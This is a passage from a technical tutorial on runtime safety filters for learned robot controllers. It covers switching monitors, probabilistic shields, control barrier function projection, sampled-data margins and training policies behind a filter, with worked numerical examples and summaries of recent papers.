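For cruise control, Ames and colleagues give both an "optimal" barrier function and a "conservative" one. The first describes the largest safe set when the model ignores rolling resistance. The second has a much simpler formula but excludes some safe states. On the wall robot, the cruise-control rule would require a gap of 3.6 metres at 2 m/s, while the exact set requires only 1 metre. The simpler rule is valid at that speed, but it would keep the robot out of much of a small room.

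Lunardi and colleagues measured this trade-off in 400 simulated reaching tasks per controller. A controller that planned 15 steps ahead with no safe set failed in almost 70% of the tasks by hitting an obstacle or a joint limit. One that required every plan to end at a standstill never failed, but its combined penalty for distance from the target and effort was always more than 30% above the lowest achievable.

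The controllers with a learned set had intermediate results. In tests with plans of 45 steps, a larger safety margin raised their extra cost from about 15% to about 18%, partly because they aborted more often and stopped far from the target. With margins above 30%, the best of them failed in fewer than 2% of the tasks. A 30% margin would lower the wall robot's speed limit at a 1-metre gap from 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s.

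Model predictive shielding avoids part of this trade-off because the set that needs a proof can be tiny, such as the parked states. Simulating the backup plan while the robot is running extends this set to every state from which the backup works. The learned policy can use all of these states if the simulation finishes before the next action is due.

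## Deciding when to override the learned controller

A Simplex-style filter either accepts the proposed action unchanged or hands control to a fallback controller. Given a safe set S, the rule for choosing is:

accept the action if every state it could lead to within one control period is in S; otherwise use the fallback.

When a command's outcome is uncertain, every possible outcome has to pass the monitor's check. On a wet floor, for example, the same command can produce a range of speeds. The wall robot's equations give a single outcome, and its safe set contains the states with h = d − v²/4 ≥ 0. While the robot moves forward, h never rises, so the monitor only has to compute h at the end of the period.

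Suppose the robot is at d = 1.5 and v = 2, and the network proposes full acceleration twice in a row.

| | Gap d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | h (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| After one period at +1 m/s² | 1.295 | 2.1 | 0.1925 | accept |
| After a second period at +1 m/s² | 1.08 | 2.2 | −0.13 | refuse |

The monitor blocks the second acceleration, so the robot brakes from d = 1.295 and never reaches the state in the last row. Stopping from 2.1 m/s takes 1.1025 metres, so if the robot keeps braking, it stops about 0.19 metres short of the line in front of the wall. Braking at only 0.2 m/s² would also have kept h above zero for that period, but a filter that can only switch controllers must use the fallback's action.

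### Why the rule keeps the robot safe

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in S. Suppose it is in S at some step. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, the check has established that the robot stays in S for the next period. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over, and it can keep the robot in S from any state in S. Either way, the robot is in S at the next step. Since no state in S violates the rule, the robot never breaks it.

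This argument holds even if the network proposes the worst possible action every time. It does require a safe starting state, a model whose predictions include what actually happens, and a fallback that acts on time. If a busy processor delayed the brake command in the example by one period while the robot coasted, h would fall from 0.19 to −0.02, and the robot would overrun the line by nearly two centimetres.

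The monitor also has to check the next state, not the current one. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) uses a current-state rule for a four-legged robot that learns while walking through a forest. The learned controller acts while the robot is inside the safety limits, and a conventional controller takes over once the robot is outside them. On the wall robot, this rule would allow the second acceleration because h is still 0.19 then. The fallback would take over at h = −0.13, too late to stop before the line. A current-state rule can work if engineers set the limits tightly enough that the fallback can recover from just outside them, but the safety argument then depends on that margin.

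### Looking further ahead on a real robot

It is hard to judge from theory alone how far the model can be trusted. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested the switching rule on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Their fallback was a simple path-following controller. Before the robot ran, they computed the position and heading errors from which this controller would bring it back to the path without straying more than 1 metre. The monitor then predicted the result of each command and checked whether the fallback could still recover from that state.

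The main controller's steering was reversed to provoke failures. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. That prediction time was far too short on the real robot. The totals below combine all the tests on circular tracks.

| Prediction time (s) | Takeovers by the fallback | Violations | Largest deviation (m) |
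|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction compensates by making the fallback take over sooner. With a two-period prediction, for example, the wall robot's monitor would have rejected the first acceleration. But Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75-second prediction time by trial and error, so the proof for the idealised robot does not apply to the real one. They suggest including the missing effects in the safety analysis. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, so computing time was not the obstacle.

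### Tables of allowed actions

If the model has a finite number of states, a computer can apply the rule to every state and action in advance and store the results in a table. This is the classical form of a shield. A coarse version of the wall robot moves in whole cells, at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it slows down by one, holds its speed or speeds up by one, and then moves at the new speed. It crashes if the move needs more cells than are left before the wall.

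| Cells left | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | slow | none |
| 1 or 2 | hold, speed up | slow, hold | slow |
| 3 or more | hold, speed up | slow, hold, speed up | slow, hold |

The computer first deletes every action that causes an immediate crash. This leaves no action at speed 2 with 0 cells left, so it marks that state as unsafe and deletes the actions that lead there, such as holding speed 2 with 2 cells left. The computer repeats these steps until nothing changes. The states that still have an action form the safe set, and at run time the shield only has to look up the remaining actions for the current state.

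*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees that such a table gives when a failure must never happen. No policy can cause a failure with the shield in place, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Both guarantees hold only within the model, a Markov decision process (MDP) in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities, so the table above is wrong if the real robot sometimes skids an extra cell.

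### Shields that tolerate some risk

Once the model includes the skid, the classical shield may block most actions on a slippery floor, because it blocks any action that could eventually lead to a failure, however unlikely. A user might prefer to accept, say, a 1% chance of failure per run.

Heck and colleagues prove that, in some models, no shield of the usual kind can then keep both guarantees. In a robot version of their five-state counterexample, the robot enters corridor A or corridor B with equal probability. Each corridor offers a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in a crash, and the user tolerates a 50% chance of crashing. A policy that is reckless in only one corridor is therefore acceptable, whichever corridor it is. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy has to allow the reckless action in both corridors, so it also allows a policy that is reckless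 in both and always crashes. The shield cannot prevent this because it has no information, when the robot is in A, about what the policy would have done in B.

An earlier design, the δ-shield, avoids the problem by giving up the safety guarantee. It compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action and ignores the risks the robot has already taken, so several small risks can add up to more than the limit. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, on a power-management task, a δ-shield blocked no actions and left the chance of failure at 48%, although the limit was 20% or lower.

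To keep the guarantee, a shield can assume the worst about every branch the robot did not take, but in tests by Heck and colleagues this was about as restrictive as the classical shield. They get better results by building the shield from recorded runs. They start with the classical shield and go through the choices the policy made, permitting each one only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows would still meet the limit. In the corridor example, the first reckless action in the log uses up the whole allowance, so the other reckless action stays blocked.

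On a small grid with slippery cells, one policy had a 12.5% chance of failure, within the 20% limit. The classical shield allowed only 2% of the policy's choices, while the shield built from recorded runs allowed 97%. A version that starts without records and learns between runs allowed 94%. It must not update during a run, because it could then permit the reckless action in whichever corridor the robot entered. All these shields assume that the transition probabilities are exactly right.

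### Robust shields for uncertain models

In practice someone has to estimate the probabilities from data. If an action has not failed in 100 trials, the obvious estimate of its failure probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from such intervals and always assumes the worst probabilities they allow.

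Their shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of failure the policy is still allowed. With each action, the policy must also assign a budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets can't exceed the current one. Suppose the current budget is 5% and an action leads to one of two states, the second with a probability between 40% and 60%. The policy may assign 2% to the first state and 7% to the second, because the worst-case average is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 7% = 5%. It may not assign a state a budget below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

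Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits only safe policies and, if the risk bound is computed exactly, admits every safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their shield receives more information. In the corridor example, the policy would have to declare before entering either corridor which one gets the budget for reckless behaviour.

For a real system, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in the experiments. The method requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety, and either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each. Without one of these, no amount of data can rule out a rare transition that has never occurred. The method also requires many samples, and with too few, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the safety limit. Shields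 that used point estimates instead of intervals often earned more reward, but frequently missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate the safe set itself, including for continuous states. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the robot inside for N steps with a chosen probability. The guarantee weakens over longer runs, so 99% for 100 steps becomes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for 10,000 steps. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear combination of features the engineers already know. Its theorem covers only a fixed set. Hashimoto and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for a shield that keeps enlarging the set by reusing the same data, which they call a practical template.

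### Recovery-based shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) extends model predictive shielding to robots whose equations of motion are unknown. It learns the motion from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. The shield predicts one step of the learned policy followed by up to N steps of the backup. It accepts the learned policy's action only if, with high probability, the robot avoids all violations and returns to a small safe set.

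In this probabilistic version of the induction, the robot can return to the safe set at each step with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is that step's share of the permitted risk. The sum of these shares bounds the risk of the whole run. To stay below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may use only 0.001% on average, which requires very reliable error ranges. Goodall also assumes that a backup controller and its safe set are already available, but these can be the hardest parts to obtain for a new robot.

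Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, remove part of this assumption by learning the backup policy together with the main one. Their shield accepts an action if the backup's risk of a later violation would stay below the step's share. What they can guarantee depends on what they know:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the limit holds from the first training step.
- If the learner estimates them, the limit holds with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough.
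- If the learner estimates only the risk, without a model, the guarantee applies once the estimates have converged.

The last two cases offer no protection early in training. All three cases assume that the backup is safe enough from every starting state and that the consequences of a dangerous action appear within a fixed number of steps. The proofs also cover only finite models. For Atari and other image-based tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli use neural networks, so the guarantees depend on how accurate those networks are.

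With exact probabilities, RECREG earned higher returns than ProbShield on four small tasks. ProbShield divides a risk budget among the next states. In theory it excludes fewer safe policies than RECREG, but the learner has to choose how to divide the budget as well as which action to take, which makes good policies harder to find.

### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, returning control as soon as the check passes is safe but can make the robot jerk. Suppose the wall robot's network keeps proposing full acceleration. After the refusal at 2.1 m/s, the fallback brakes for five periods, down to 1.1 m/s. One period of acceleration would leave h at 0.02, so the monitor accepts it. The robot speeds up for a tenth of a second and then has to brake for another six periods. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*.

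Monitors usually prevent rapid switching between controllers with hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use two regions in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. The safe controller takes over when the robot could leave the larger region before the next check, and it returns control only when the robot is in a smaller, "safer" region. They tested this on drones whose standard controllers flew well for most of a mission but sometimes overshot corners and hit obstacles. Keeping the safe controller in charge for the rest of the flight would have given up the standard controllers' good performance.

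Jäger and colleagues likewise wait until their robot is well inside the region from which the fallback can recover. Shrinking the return region by a further 10% or 20% made no systematic difference in simulation, probably because the region was already far from the boundary where the fallback takes over.

Other designs use a timer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the robot under the safe controller for a minimum time, because switching too quickly between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each is stable on its own. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) returns control to a data-driven controller only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds, and proves that its conditions for reaching the goal still hold with this delay.

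A stricter return condition can also leave the robot stuck under the fallback controller. If the wall robot's monitor required h to reach 0.5 before returning control, it would never do so, because full braking leaves h at 0.19. Desai and colleagues avoid this by requiring a safe controller that keeps the robot in the larger region and brings it to the smaller one. To meet this requirement, the wall robot would need a fallback that can reverse.

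### When the fallback cannot finish the task

A fallback may keep the robot safe but leave it unable to do its job. For example, the wall robot can stand in front of the line indefinitely while the network keeps outputting the same forbidden acceleration. The robot satisfies the safety rule at every step but never completes its delivery.

For some robots, the right response is to abandon the task. The safe controller on Desai and colleagues' surveillance drone stops the patrol and lands when the battery runs low. The drone must start landing while it still has enough charge to finish, so the safety condition includes the battery level.

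If the task still matters, a monitor has to detect when the robot stops making progress. *Back on Track* (2026) adds such a monitor to a robot arm, using earlier runs to learn to estimate whether the current policy is on course to finish. When the estimate indicates that it is not, a planner uses a learned model to find a short correction, carries it out and returns control to the policy. The estimate has little effect for about the first three seconds, because even successful runs look stuck until the arm has left its starting position. This method can rescue a stalled task, but it does not replace the safety check, because both the estimate and the planner's model are learned.

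The filter can also fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets requirements for an aircraft that a neural network flies as a wingman. If an error stops the filter from correcting a dangerous command, the filter must inform the human pilot and send a signal that automatically gives the pilot control. An unmanned robot needs an equivalent plan. For the wall robot, it could be as simple as brakes that engage when the monitor stops sending commands.

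## Projecting an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

Action projection changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. A filter that can only switch controllers often brakes harder than necessary, as the wall robot's filter did.

### The formula for one constraint

If p is the proposed action and u is the action that goes to the motors, the filter has to

minimise ‖u − p‖², with u satisfying the safety constraints.

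The simplest constraint on an action u is linear, n·u ≤ b, where n is a vector, b is a number, and n·u is the sum of the products of matching components. If the action has two components, a straight line separates the allowed actions from the forbidden ones, and n is perpendicular to that line and points towards the forbidden side.

If p satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest allowed action is on the line, and the shortest way there runs along n, so u = p − t·n for some number t. Putting this into n·u = b gives t = (n·p − b)/‖n‖², and therefore

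u = p − [(n·p − b)/‖n‖²]·n

Suppose a robot takes velocity commands in the plane, a wall lies in the direction n = (0.6, 0.8), and the robot may approach it at no more than b = 0.5 m/s. The policy proposes (1, 0.5). Then n·p = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 0.5 too much. Since n has length 1, the filter sends

u = (1, 0.5) − 0.5·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.1)

The projection reduces the robot's speed towards the wall and leaves its speed along the wall unchanged, which turns its direction of travel by about 18 degrees. Halving the command to (0.5, 0.25) would have met the constraint without changing the direction, but that action is slightly further from the proposal (0.56 instead of 0.5).

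Which safe action is closest depends on how the filter measures distance. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula with adjustable weights. If squared changes to the second component count four times as much as those to the first, the closest safe action in the example becomes roughly (0.42, 0.31).

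### The barrier condition as a limit on the action

The constraint usually comes from a control barrier function h. In its simplest form the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is now a positive number. To see why this keeps h non-negative, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)·(dh/dt + α·h), which the condition makes non-negative, so the product never falls below its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) again gives

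h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0. In the worst case h shrinks by the same fraction every second and never crosses zero.

In most robot models the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The rate dh/dt is then also linear in the action, and the barrier condition is a constraint of the form n·u ≤ b. For the wall robot, h = d − v²/4 changes at the rate −v·(1 + a/2). Requiring this to be at least −α·h and solving for a gives, when v is positive,

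a ≤ 2αh/v − 2

At d = 1.5 and v = 2, h is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5·α − 2. The table shows what the filter does to a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s², and how close the robot can get at 2 m/s before the filter starts to reduce that acceleration.

| α (per second) | Limit on a at d = 1.5, v = 2 | Action sent | Gap at which the filter first reduces +1 at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 m |
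| 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.6 m |
| 10 | +3 | +1 (unchanged) | 1.3 m |

A small α makes the robot slow down early and gently, which wastes space in a small room. With a large α, the filter corrects the policy later and more abruptly. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) also describes higher values as making the constraint less restrictive but more short-sighted.

As α grows, the filter approaches a switch that acts only at the last moment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this extreme as a filter that accepts every command inside the safe set and calls a safety controller at the boundary. In continuous time, such a switch would let the wall robot, moving at 2 m/s, accelerate if the gap was more than 1 metre and make it brake fully at 1 metre. Ames and colleagues point out that control laws built on boundary conditions alone are discontinuous and may chatter.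 Their barrier condition also limits the action inside the safe set, and under mild assumptions the action changes continuously with the state. At d = 1.295 and v = 2.1, where the switching filter braked at 2 m/s², a projection filter with α = 5 brakes at about 1.1 m/s².

### Several constraints at once

A real robot has several obstacles to avoid and a limit on each motor. Each obstacle and each limit adds a linear constraint. Finding the closest action that satisfies all of them is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. If any action satisfies the constraints, exactly one is closest.

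Applying the one-constraint formula to each constraint in turn doesn't generally work. Suppose a second obstacle in the planar example requires the second velocity component to be at least 0.3. The earlier answer, (0.7, 0.1), violates this constraint. Raising the component to 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.3), but the robot then approaches the wall at 0.66 m/s, which violates the first constraint again. The nearest safe velocity is about (0.43, 0.3), where both constraints are met exactly.

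When an action has two components, a program can find the nearest safe action by trying every candidate. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) does this for a simulated drone flying at a fixed height. The candidates are the proposed action, its projection onto each constraint line, and each point where two lines cross. The filter discards candidates that violate a constraint and keeps the remaining one nearest to the proposed action. Three obstacles and four acceleration limits give at most 29 candidates.

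The quadratic program can also include the robot's task. Ames and colleagues add a constraint that requires progress towards the goal. The program can relax this constraint for a penalty but cannot relax the safety constraint, so the robot gives up progress when the two conflict.

### Constraints on position alone

The drone's safety condition is about position: the squared distance to an obstacle's centre, minus the squared required distance, must not be negative. The drone's action is an acceleration, which does not appear in the first derivative of this h. The standard recipe that Garg and colleagues describe applies the barrier condition twice. The first application defines a new quantity,

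ψ = dh/dt + α₁·h

and the second requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂·ψ. Written out, this is

d²h/dt² + (α₁ + α₂)·dh/dt + α₁α₂·h ≥ 0

which does contain the acceleration, and linearly. The safety proof also runs twice. If ψ starts non-negative, it stays so, which means that dh/dt ≥ −α₁·h, and then h stays non-negative as well. The drone must therefore start outside the obstacle and also must not be approaching it too fast.

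Rahmadiansah tested this on a course with three obstacles, where the planned path ran too close to two of them. Without the filter, the drone followed the path with a root-mean-square error of 4 centimetres but came 1.42 metres inside the required clearance. With the filter, it kept the clearance with 0.6 millimetres to spare, but its error rose to 75 centimetres. Lowering both barrier constants from 2 to 1.6 increased that margin to 2.3 millimetres, and raising them to 2.4 reduced it to 0.16. The simulation had no sensor error, and any realistic amount would eliminate these margins.

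### Computing the answer in time

The filter has to finish within the control period, which can be as short as a millisecond. Once h is available, evaluating it takes little time, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that this also holds when h comes from a reachability calculation. Solving the quadratic program can take longer. A general-purpose solver may miss the deadline or run into numerical errors, and in aviation someone has to certify it for every flight situation.

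*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that replaces the solver on most steps. The formula depends on which constraints are *active*, meaning that the solution lies exactly on their boundary. Once the active constraints are identified, the program can treat them as equations and compute the action directly. Identifying them is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

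The method assumes that the active constraints are the same as at the previous step, since a robot moves only a little in one period. It computes the action from the formula, then checks that the action satisfies all the other constraints and that each constraint assumed to be active is actually restricting the action. If both checks pass, the action is provably the one an exact solver would return. If either fails, the program falls back on a solver or a search.

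In a simulation of three drones among 16 obstacles, with 72 constraints in all, the method needed the solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps and was 6.74 times faster on average. In an aircraft simulation it had to search for the active constraints at 8 of 3,000 steps. The saving is also useful in reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulated robots may each need a filtered action at every step. (Projection also changes the gradients that the policy learns from, which a faster filter doesn't affect.)

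An average speed-up does not shorten the worst case, though. When the guess fails, the program still has to find the active constraints before the deadline.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

The barrier condition may demand more than the motors can deliver. Applying the double condition to the wall robot's gap, with both constants equal to 2, gives

a ≤ 4d − 4v

At d = 1.4 and v = 2 the limit is −2.4 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only −2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot with 0.4 metres to spare. This cannot happen with h = d − v²/4, which accounts for the brakes' maximum deceleration.

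The failure is easy to notice because the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The robot's next action depends on the software around the solver. In Rahmadiansah's simulation, the drone then followed the original command, clipped to the acceleration limits, which does not guarantee safety. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the problem was infeasible at 352 time steps and the drone came 1.4 metres closer to an obstacle than allowed. With a limit of 0.75 m/s², the problem always had a solution and the drone kept the required clearance. Among the runs with different acceleration limits, the failed run had the smallest tracking error because the drone had not gone around the obstacles. An engineer who compared only tracking errors would therefore have picked it.

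For one obstacle, a filter can check in advance whether the safety constraint is feasible by comparing the push away from the obstacle that the constraint requires with the largest push the motors can give. With several obstacles, each constraint may be feasible alone but conflict with the others, as when two obstacles require acceleration in opposite directions. A small linear program can check for such conflicts.

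Every remedy has a drawback. The robot can drive more slowly, react to obstacles from further away, or have stronger motors. An engineer can build the motor limits into h, which makes h harder to find. The engineer can also add *slack*, a variable that lets the program break a safety constraint slightly but adds a large penalty when it does, as Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues do in their aircraft example. The program then always returns an action, but the constraint is no longer hard. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a filter needs besides a correct optimiser, so a projection filter still needs a trusted emergency controller.

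### Safe but stuck

A projection filter can also permanently stop a robot at a safe position short of its goal. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), a round post of radius 1 is centered at (2, 0), and the robot touches the post's far side at (3, 0). The controller steers straight toward the goal, so it proposes the velocity (−3, 0), which points directly into the post. The projection removes all of this velocity and sends (0, 0). The robot doesn't move, so the same thing happens at every later step.

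Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that, with this kind of filter, these unwanted resting points occur only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would produce. Their location does not depend on α, so tuning α cannot remove them.

A small sideways nudge frees this robot, because the curve of the post deflects part of the forward command further to the side and the robot slides around the post. But if the controller corrects sideways errors four times as strongly as forward ones, the sideways correction after a nudge is stronger than the deflection, and the robot slides back to where it was stuck.

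Under the assumptions of Mestres, Chen and colleagues, a bounded obstacle in the plane always creates at least one point where a filtered robot can get stuck. At best, there is only one such point and it is unstable, so sensor noise or a slight disturbance would normally dislodge the robot. They also construct an obstacle that traps the robot at a stable point whatever stabilising controller it uses. Filtered robots can also circle forever or drift away without limit. In the logs, a stuck robot's speed is near zero and the filter corrects its action at every step, while the safety condition holds throughout.

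Chen and colleagues try to remove stable unwanted resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their algorithm simulates the filtered robot from many starting states and adjusts the controller's gains, α and the distance weights so that more runs end near the goal. The controller remains stable on its own at each iteration. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed such points. However, they develop the method only for linear systems with linear controllers, and most learned policies are nonlinear. Tuning the two together also gives up one of the main advantages of a filter, because a team that retrains the policy would have to tune the filter again.

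### A variable that runs away

A barrier function describes only part of the robot's state, and the filter can destabilise the rest. Choi and colleagues show this with a linear system of three variables in which the filter has to keep x₁ non-negative. The action is the acceleration of x₁, whose speed is x₂. The third variable follows

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The last term makes x₃ grow by itself once it is positive. A controller can bring it down only by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while. The unfiltered controller can do this and settles at its target. With the constants that Choi and colleagues chose, the filter keeps 3x₁ + x₂ non-negative, so a positive x₃ can only grow. In their simulation, x₃ diverged while x₁ stayed within its constraint. They conclude that a designer must not use this filter on this system.

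The second example is a cart balancing a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away and would soon have reached the end of a real track. A plot of h alone would have shown nothing unusual, so engineers need to watch the whole state when they test a filter.

One remedy is to add a constraint that keeps the remaining variables stable. In both examples this worked once the system had a second actuator, such as a motor between cart and pole. With a single actuator, Choi and colleagues stabilised a version of the cart that included drag by designing the controller around the barrier condition, but only with a high barrier constant. The cart settled with a constant of 10 but still drifted with the more cautious setting of 2. Their analysis assumes unlimited motor force, and they warn that real limits can make stabilisation harder.

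### Violations between two control steps

The proof that h stays non-negative assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant, but a computer checks it only once per period and holds the action until the next check. With α = 20, the condition allows the wall robot to coast at d = 1.1 and v = 2, because h is 0.1 and the limit on a is 0. One period later, the robot is at d = 0.9, still moving at 2 m/s, and can no longer stop before the line.

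A smaller α would have prevented this, but no value of α prevents every such failure. Suppose the robot stands still exactly on the line. Since v = 0, dh/dt is zero for every acceleration, so the condition allows even +1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds at that acceleration, the robot is 5 millimetres over the line and moving. In a log, such failures appear as small negative values of h even though every check passed.

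Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the condition. Their best version, with h positive on the safe side, is

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)·h + T·η/2

where T is the control period, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and η is a bound on how quickly dh/dt can fall during the period. For the wall robot η is 1.5 m/s², reached at full acceleration. With T = 0.1 and γ = 1, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −10h + 0.075. A robot at rest may now accelerate only if h is at least 0.0075, so it loses the last 7.5 millimetres before the line. Within that strip no action passes the stricter check, and the filter needs a simple rule such as holding the brakes.

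This loss shrinks with the square of the period, so at T = 0.01 it would be 0.075 millimetres. Older margins shrink only in proportion to the period at best, and they can be too large to use. Breeden and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving around a circular obstacle of radius 10. At a period of 0.1 seconds, the margin from earlier work shrank the safe set by at least 10⁴² units, which ruled out any useful motion, while the new margin shrank it by as little as 0.013. In a test with a corridor 0.3 units wide, only vehicles with the new margin got through.

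Another approach, from *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), limits how much h may fall from one sample to the next and adds a margin to cover the time in between. The wall robot doesn't need the margin because its h is lowest at the end of each period. In general, this check requires predicting the next state, and the resulting constraint on the action may no longer be linear, which makes the optimisation harder.

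The least demanding option is to sample quickly and accept a small error. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the sampling error is small enough, the robot stays in a slightly enlarged safe set. An engineer can compensate by moving the boundary of the safe set inward by the same amount.

### Slowing down along the planned path

The correction in all these filters may push the robot off its path. This is a particular problem for policies trained by imitating people, because the push can take the robot to positions that never appeared in the demonstrations. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, propose a filter called PACS that keeps the robot on its path and changes only its speed.

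PACS was designed for *diffusion policies*, neural networks that start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of actions. It turns the sequence into waypoints and computes the fastest motion through them that respects the arm's limits. Up to 1,000 times a second, it generates a plan that follows this motion a little further and then brakes to a stop along the same path. To check the plan, it computes all the space that the robot and any nearby person could occupy while the plan runs, allowing for measurement errors and the person's maximum speed. If the plan passes, the robot carries on; otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed. The safety argument is the same induction as for a switching filter.

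For tasks without contact, a plan passes only if the robot is stationary whenever it and the person could touch. For tasks such as handing over an object, PACS allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold for the body part in contact. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

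Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated manipulation tasks with an object moving across the table. They averaged the results over 100 runs per task.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 91% |
| PACS motion planning, safety stops switched off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact with a moving robot | 69% |
| PACS, limited contact energy | 72% |
| Control barrier function filter | 4% |

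The safety stops themselves barely reduce performance. The drop from 91% to 70% comes from the different way of driving the arm, and Römer and colleagues attribute it mainly to small errors in converting hand positions to joint angles. The barrier filter used the same conversion, so these errors cannot explain all of its poor result.

The experiments on a real arm covered three tasks: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and bringing a fork to a mouth (a printed face in the measured runs). The average success rate was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. Without PACS, the robot violated the safety limits in every run, for 56% of the time on average, while no violations were recorded with it. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier filter in 43%. Recordings showed the barrier filter pushing the arm away from the person into positions from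 which the policy often failed to recover. PACS also took less time to compute each safety step, 0.20 milliseconds compared with 0.64 for the barrier filter.

These tasks suit a filter that waits, because the person's hand eventually moves away. If someone left a box on the planned path, PACS would stop the robot in front of it until the policy produced a different path. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work on replanning. PACS also assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table but not for an aeroplane. A barrier filter can steer the robot around the box, but a policy trained only on demonstrations may be unable to continue from where the robot ends up.

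## Training a policy that will run behind the filter

A policy that performed well in training can do badly once a filter starts correcting its actions. Suppose a network learned to steer around boxes by passing within a centimetre of them. A filter with a 10-centimetre margin pushes the robot onto a wider path, where the network may not have been trained. Training with the filter in place can prevent this, but the corrections also hide information the policy could have learned from.

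### Where the filter goes during training

A team can train the policy without a filter and add one at deployment. This is the only option for a policy that nobody can retrain, and it keeps the policy and the filter independent. However, there is no filter to prevent crashes during training, and the policy isn't trained with the filter's corrections.

The filter can also run during training as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, the robot executes the corrected action, and the learning algorithm stores the *proposed* action with the reward and the next state. The algorithm needs no changes, because the corrections appear in its data as part of how the robot responds to actions.

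Another option is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The algorithm then stores the *corrected* action and, when adjusting the network, accounts for how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected action. Action projection usually allows this calculation. A switching filter doesn't allow it once the fallback controller takes over, because the action no longer depends on the proposal.

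*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter in the environment with the same filter built into the policy. Projection causes the same side effect in both versions, but to different degrees.

### Action aliasing

Projection sends many different proposals to the same safe action. In the planar example, a wall lies in the direction n = (0.6, 0.8) and the robot may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. These three proposals differ only in how fast they approach the wall:

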